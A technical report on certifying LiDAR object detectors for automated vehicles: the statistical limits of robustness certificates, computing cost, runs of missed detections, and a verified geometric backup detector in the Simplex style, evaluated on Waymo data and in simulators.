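A new street will never match a recorded one to within 1 cm at every point, so no test certificate covers it directly. The test results carry over only as a statistical estimate of the share of new sweeps that the method would certify.

This estimate is weaker than the number of test sweeps suggests, because many sweeps come from the same scene. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled sweeps from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. If a detector were certified on all of them, treating the sweeps as independent would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.05% on the share of new sweeps without a certificate. Treating each scene as one test would give a limit of 2% on the share of new scenes that contain such a sweep. *COMMIT*'s scenarios come from only 15 simulated locations, so even a perfect result would leave a limit of 18% if the locations were independent.

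All of these limits depend on the new roads resembling the test roads. For the UN rules, the European Commission has proposed guidance on how to judge whether tests cover enough (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The criteria are the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these can robustly demonstrate coverage on its own. Counting certified sweeps would be a poor substitute for assessing all four.

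### Running in time

If the LiDAR makes 10 sweeps a second, the detector has 0.1 seconds to process each one. Proofs by bound propagation take much longer, but engineers can compute them in advance. The computing time limits how much they can test. IoUCert needed about 405 seconds per image in its brightness test. At that speed, certifying every sweep from one hour of driving would take about 169 days on one machine.

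A more serious problem with smoothing is that the vehicle must run the smoothed detector. By the earlier estimate, processing 10 sweeps a second would take 160 graphics cards, even with only 100 noisy copies of each sweep. A manufacturer that certified the smoothed detector but installed the ordinary one would have no guarantee for the software on the road.

A certificate applies to only one set of network weights, so a software update that changes the weights requires a new certificate. Running *COMMIT*'s rotation tests would take about 69 days on one GPU, so a developer who releases a new network every month would need several GPUs for this small test alone.

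### Errors over successive sweeps

A car can usually tolerate one bad sweep. At 50 km/h, it needs about 16 m to stop. If an object first appears 30 m ahead, the car can miss it in about ten sweeps before it has to brake, ignoring other delays. The tracker, which links detections over time, can also bridge a short gap once it has found the object.

The danger is therefore a long run of misses. Suppose an object is always in view and the detector misses it in 2% of sweeps. If the misses are independent, a run of five or more occurs about once in 9,000 hours. But the causes of misses often persist, such as a pedestrian's dark coat that reflects little laser light. If the chance of a miss rises to 80% after each miss, the overall miss rate can still be 2%, but runs of five or more occur about 59 times per hour.

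Worst-case certificates have an advantage when disturbances are related from one sweep to the next. If every sweep in a sequence has a valid certificate against missed objects, no series of misses can occur. But if only 90% of sweeps are certified, the uncertified 10% may well occur together, when the object is distant or partly hidden.

SMIRK's safety case requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences recorded at 10 images a second, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. A certificate could likewise guarantee detection in at least four of five images, which should be easier to prove than detection in all five.

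Certified positions can also produce a poor estimate of speed. Suppose each predicted position is within 10 cm of the truck's true one. The apparent movement between two sweeps 0.1 seconds apart can then be wrong by up to 20 cm, and the speed by up to 2 m/s. A planner that uses this speed to predict the truck's position 0.2 seconds ahead could add an error of 40 cm. Comparing positions one second apart reduces the maximum speed error to 0.2 m/s, but the software then reacts more slowly when the truck brakes.

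### Confidence, failure rates and harm per hour

If a sampling-based certificate has 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that unlucky samples lead the method to certify a claim that is false for a given sweep. This does not mean that at least 95% of certificates are correct, because the share that are wrong also depends on how often the claim is false.

Suppose a method tests 1,000 sweeps and certifies every sweep for which the claim is true.

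| Claim true | Claim false | Wrong certificates expected, at most | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 31% |

A certificate is wrong if some disturbance it covers would make the detector fail. The vehicle may never encounter that disturbance, so a wrong certificate does not mean that the detector has failed. The detector can also fail on a sweep with a valid certificate if the certificate does not cover the disturbance.

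At 36,000 sweeps an hour, 95% confidence allows up to 1,800 wrong certificates an hour on average. Raising the confidence takes few additional noisy copies of each sweep when the copies agree. Suppose a certificate requires 75% of the vote and every copy votes the same way. Then 11 copies are enough for 95% confidence, and 37 limit the expected number of wrong certificates to one per hour. With 93 copies, the limit is one in 10 million hours.

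If certified accuracy is 95%, then 5% of sweeps, or 1,800 an hour at 10 sweeps a second, are either wrong or have no guarantee, though most of them may still be safe.

None of these figures is a rate of harm. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. That is one death in 10 million hours, or in 360 billion sweeps. To compare a detector with this limit, a safety case needs an estimate such as

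deaths per hour = e × p × c × s,

where e is the number of situations per hour in which the car must react to an object, p is the chance that the detector loses the object for too long, c is the chance that this leads to a collision, and s is the chance that the collision kills someone.

Suppose there are ten such situations an hour, half of the failures lead to a collision, and one collision in 50 is fatal. The rate of fatal collisions per hour is then 0.1 × p, so p has to be below one in a million even if nothing else about the car causes a death. A certificate can help lower p but provides no information about the other three numbers. A proposal from the standards body SAE for the UN guidance would likewise judge whether a risk is unreasonable by how often a performance problem occurs and how severe it is.

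### Is certification worth the effort?

The best argument for certificates is that tests cannot rule out a disturbance nobody has tried, which matters most for deliberate attacks. If one disturbance in a billion makes a detector lose a pedestrian, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it and use it repeatedly. A deterministic certificate rules out such a disturbance, and a failed proof may reveal a weakness that engineers can fix. For a narrow claim such as "no five deleted points can hide this car", a correct proof is more convincing than any amount of testing.

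The argument against robustness certificates is that small disturbances may cause few of the failures that matter. Suppose a detector loses an object for too long in 100 of every million situations, and that five of these failures come from small point shifts, 35 from rain and spray, and 60 from objects it was not trained to recognise. A perfect certificate against small shifts would prevent five failures, while a second sensor that catches 90% of all the failures would prevent 90.

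Testing can also measure the failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a manufacturer would need about 3 million relevant situations without a failure. If each car met ten an hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would collect these in a month. The same fleet would need more than eight years without a death to show directly that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Near misses can provide earlier warnings. In European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

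Redundancy offers less protection when sensors fail for the same reason. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. If fog or another shared cause makes the second sensor miss 5% of the objects that the first one misses, both miss one object in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A manufacturer that relies on redundancy has to show that such shared failures are rare, and an attacker may deliberately cause them.

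Certificates can also make a car too cautious. Suppose two rows of parked cars leave a gap of 3 m. Adding a worst-case margin of 0.55 m to each row reduces the gap to 1.9 m, which is narrower than many cars with their mirrors. The planner would not drive the car through, even though human drivers use such gaps every day.

For the large detectors in use today, testing and redundancy deserve most of the effort. Certification makes more sense where an attack is plausible, or for a component simple enough to prove correct, such as a backup detector that only checks for obstacles close to the car.

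## Verified geometric detection as a backup

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple backup detector that uses the geometry of the laser beams and can run beside an unverified neural detector. The paper derives how tall an obstacle at a given distance must be for the detector to be certain to find it.

The approach comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller monitors a more capable one and takes over when necessary. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

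### What the backup has to report

Bansal and colleagues give the backup a much weaker specification than one for 3D boxes. For each obstacle, it must report the distance to the nearest point and a line on the road that the vehicle cannot cross without a collision. It may underestimate the distance, which only makes the vehicle more cautious, but any overestimate must be bounded.

The backup doesn't need to classify obstacles, because avoiding a collision depends only on which parts of the road are occupied. An obstacle's height matters only if the vehicle might fit underneath. The backup doesn't need to detect an object completely hidden behind a wall as long as it detects the wall.

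The choice to detect obstacles without classifying them follows from crash investigations. In all four fatal crashes that the researchers tabulate, the driving system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. In one of them, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person, a failure that cannot occur in a detector without classes.

### Telling obstacles from road

The detector uses depth clustering, an algorithm Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss designed for mobile robots (*Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*). The algorithm arranges a sweep as a range image with one row per laser beam and one column per direction. In each column, it computes the slope between each point and the next, starting with the lowest beam.

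The slope between two points is about 0° on a flat road and about 90° on the back of a van. In the version that Bansal and colleagues analyse, the algorithm marks a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes there by more than 10°, and it also marks every higher point in the column. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points into objects. The algorithm needs no training, and one processor core on a small onboard computer can process 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds.

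### How tall an obstacle must be

Let H_L be the height of the sensor and ξ_r the angle of beam r below the horizontal, with beams numbered from the lowest upwards. At a distance D, the beam's height above the road is

H_r(D) = H_L − D tan ξ_r.

Let r be the lowest beam that is still above the road at distance D. The theorem states that the algorithm detects an obstacle of height h at this distance if and only if one of two conditions holds:

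- At least two beams hit it, so h ≥ H_{r+1}(D).
- Only beam r hits it, and the slope from the last road point to the obstacle, atan(H_r(D) / |D − H_L / tan ξ_{r−1}|), exceeds the threshold of 10°.

Two beams are enough because the line between their points is vertical. The slope rises from 0° on the road to 90° on the obstacle in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more.

Suppose the sensor is 2.184 m above the road, as on Waymo's cars, and its 64 beams are evenly spaced between 2.4° above the horizontal and 17.6° below it. Neighbouring beams are then 0.32° apart. Three beams matter for an obstacle 30 m away.

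| Angle below the horizontal | Where the beam lands |
|---|---|
| 4.27° | On the road, 0.73 m in front of the obstacle |
| 3.95° | 11.3 cm above the road at the obstacle |
| 3.63° | 28 cm above the road at the obstacle |

If the obstacle is 20 cm tall, only the middle beam hits it. The slope from the road point is atan(0.113 / 0.73) = 8.8°, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm classifies the obstacle as road. An obstacle at least 28 cm tall gets two points and is certain to be found.

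With evenly spaced beams, the required height is at most 18 cm at 20 m and 77 cm at 75 m. Bansal and colleagues used the sensor's actual beam angles and got values below 50 cm at every distance up to 75 m, presumably because the real beams are closer together near the horizon.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem depends on three physical conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns from the first thing it hits.
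- The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it, which means about 7 cm at 30 m and 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, which rules out obstacles closer than about 6.7 m. Additional sensors mounted lower on the car can cover that area.

The basic version also assumes a vertical obstacle that touches the ground, a road with a constant slope, and exact distance measurements. Bansal and colleagues then relax each assumption. A leaning surface must be steeper than the 10° threshold. If there is a gap under the obstacle, as with a lorry's trailer, the calculation starts with the first beam that hits its side. If the road starts to rise between the last road point and the obstacle, the same method works with adjusted heights. For slopes that start closer to the vehicle, the paper describes the changes but does not give the full condition.

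Measurement errors of up to 2 cm in each distance make little difference in the example. They can tilt the line between the two points on the obstacle from 90° to about 76°, which is still a far larger change than 10°.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only the separation of obstacles from road. The full algorithm also filters noise and groups points, and these steps could discard an obstacle that the first step found. Bansal and colleagues wrote in an earlier manuscript that including the components that improve precision would invalidate their model. The original algorithm also smooths the slopes in each column, which could reduce the sharp change that the proof relies on.

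### Missed obstacles in Waymo data

Bansal and colleagues tested the full algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the 202 in the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set. A detection counted if it covered at least 75% of the obstacle's near side and overestimated the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%.

| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for a beam to hit the road first | 93,030 |
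| At risk of a collision before the vehicle could stop | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Possible misses, reviewed by hand | 163 |

The researchers looked at each possible miss in a 3D viewer. In 153 cases, they judged that the labelled box was larger than the real object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, which came from consecutive frames, the algorithm had split the same vehicle into two boxes. They counted all 163 as detected, leaving no misses.

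The result of "none in 7,565" is good evidence, but weaker than it sounds. The researchers reviewed only the apparent failures, so they would not have noticed any detection that the automatic check wrongly accepted. The obstacles also come from only 16 scenes. If the scenes are independent, up to 17% of similar scenes could contain a miss, at 95% confidence. The test did not count false alarms.

### From detection range to a speed limit

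*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) connects the backup to a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The backup compares its obstacles with the neural detector's and brakes if the neural detector has missed one that the vehicle might hit. It releases the brakes once the neural detector reports the obstacle, even if the vehicle then hits the obstacle, because swerving could be worse.

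Braking only helps if the vehicle is slow enough to stop within the range at which detection is certain. Let D be this range minus a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking starts. The vehicle travels vL during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

(The published formula puts the last term inside the square root, but this version follows from the paper's own derivation.)

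Bansal and colleagues obtain a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated 32-beam sensor and obstacles at least 0.75 m tall. This limit implies that detection is certain only within about 21 m, although the sensor has a range of 100 m. More beams would raise the limit.

The 64 km/h limit is slightly too high because it is based on a delay of 0.01 seconds. The backup took almost 0.05 seconds to compute in the worst case, and the LiDAR may not scan a new obstacle until its next sweep, 0.1 seconds later. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the limit is 60 km/h. If the car also brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 7.5 m/s², the limit falls to 54 km/h.

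The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with a car in the vehicle's path, at eight starting speeds and ten distances. In a third of the runs, they removed the car from the neural detector's output. In those runs, the backup did as well as a vehicle that braked from the start when the starting speed was below the limit, but had more collisions above it. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and every run used the same simple scene, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software behaves as the formula predicts.

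### Missing and false laser returns

The theorem does not cover missing returns, because its first condition excludes them. A very dark, shiny or transparent surface may return nothing. In the 30 m example, losing the upper of the two points on a 28 cm obstacle would leave a slope of 8.8°, and the algorithm would miss the obstacle in that column. A car 1.8 m wide covers about 25 columns at this distance, so a few lost returns would rarely hide it. However, nobody has proved how many returns can be lost before the algorithm misses the car.

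*Perception Simplex* accounts for bad weather with a rule of thumb that divides the sensor's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. For the simulated sensor, haze reduces the range to 10 m and lowers the speed limit to about 44 km/h. Dense fog reduces the range to 1 m, but the nearest beam hits the road 3.9 m away, so there is no guarantee at any speed. The vehicle also needs a separate way to measure visibility.

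False returns mostly cause false alarms. A snowflake in front of the car creates a sharp change of slope, and every higher point in that column then counts as an obstacle, including the road behind the snowflake. The analysis excludes attackers who inject false returns with a laser.

Jackson and colleagues see snow as a reason to reject this kind of monitor. They argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless braking and detecting real dangers. A rule that brakes when 10% of the returns are close will brake for snow, while one that requires 90% may miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow would solve this but make the monitor too complex to verify.

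In their alternative, the main system has to show that the road is clear. It selects laser returns from beyond the stretch of road the vehicle needs, because each one proves that the beam's path was free. The monitor then checks that these returns are real and close enough together. The main system can leave out returns from snowflakes. A missing return cannot make an occupied road look clear, because the monitor counts only beams that came back. This handles lost returns better than the theorem does, although the vehicle still has to stop if too few beams get through.

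### Fewer needless stops

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues try to make the backup less cautious by adding two links that let it exchange information with the neural system.

One link sends the obstacles the backup detects to the planner, which can try to find a path around them. If the new plan passes the backup's safety check, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise, the vehicle brakes. The other link gives the backup the neural system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The backup then brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

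Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted component to use unproved information. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into the neural obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prove that, under this condition, a failure of the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision.

The next table shows the results in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per entry and the obstacle always hidden from the neural system.

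| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural system alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Perception Simplex can be too cautious. It stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs, which the lane link reduced to three. In a separate test of the planner link in the nuPlan simulator, the vehicle got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs.

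The lane link adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error causes a crash by itself in 10% of cases, a missed obstacle causes one in 80%, and a lane error misleads the backup in 50%. If both functions fail, the formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* give a crash probability of 10% with the original backup, 46% with the lane link and 82% with no backup. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on how often both functions fail together. In their test, both outputs came from the same end-to-end network, so a fault in its shared layers could plausibly affect both.

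### Geometric and neural guarantees compared

| | Geometric theorem | Certificate for a neural detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered | Any scene that meets the physical conditions | Limited changes to one recorded sweep |
| Output guaranteed | Something solid at this distance | Depends on the specification, and can include class and box |
| Lost returns | None allowed | Can allow a fixed number |
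| New network weights | No effect | Require a new proof |

The geometric theorem's great advantage is that it applies to roads nobody has recorded. The backup detects even an overturned lorry in the same way as any other tall obstacle. A safety case would still need evidence of how often the theorem's physical conditions hold, which engineers can measure on the road. A neural certificate against deleted points could also complement the theorem, because it covers some of the lost returns that the theorem excludes.

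The backup's main weakness is that it has no information about an obstacle's class or motion, so it may brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. The guarantee against collisions covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. If the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 7.5 m/s², it needs two seconds and 15 m to stop. A car approaching in the same lane at 10 m/s covers 20 m in that time. Detection would therefore have to be certain at 35 m, well beyond the 21 m in the simulation, and even then the vehicle would only just have stopped when the other car reached it.
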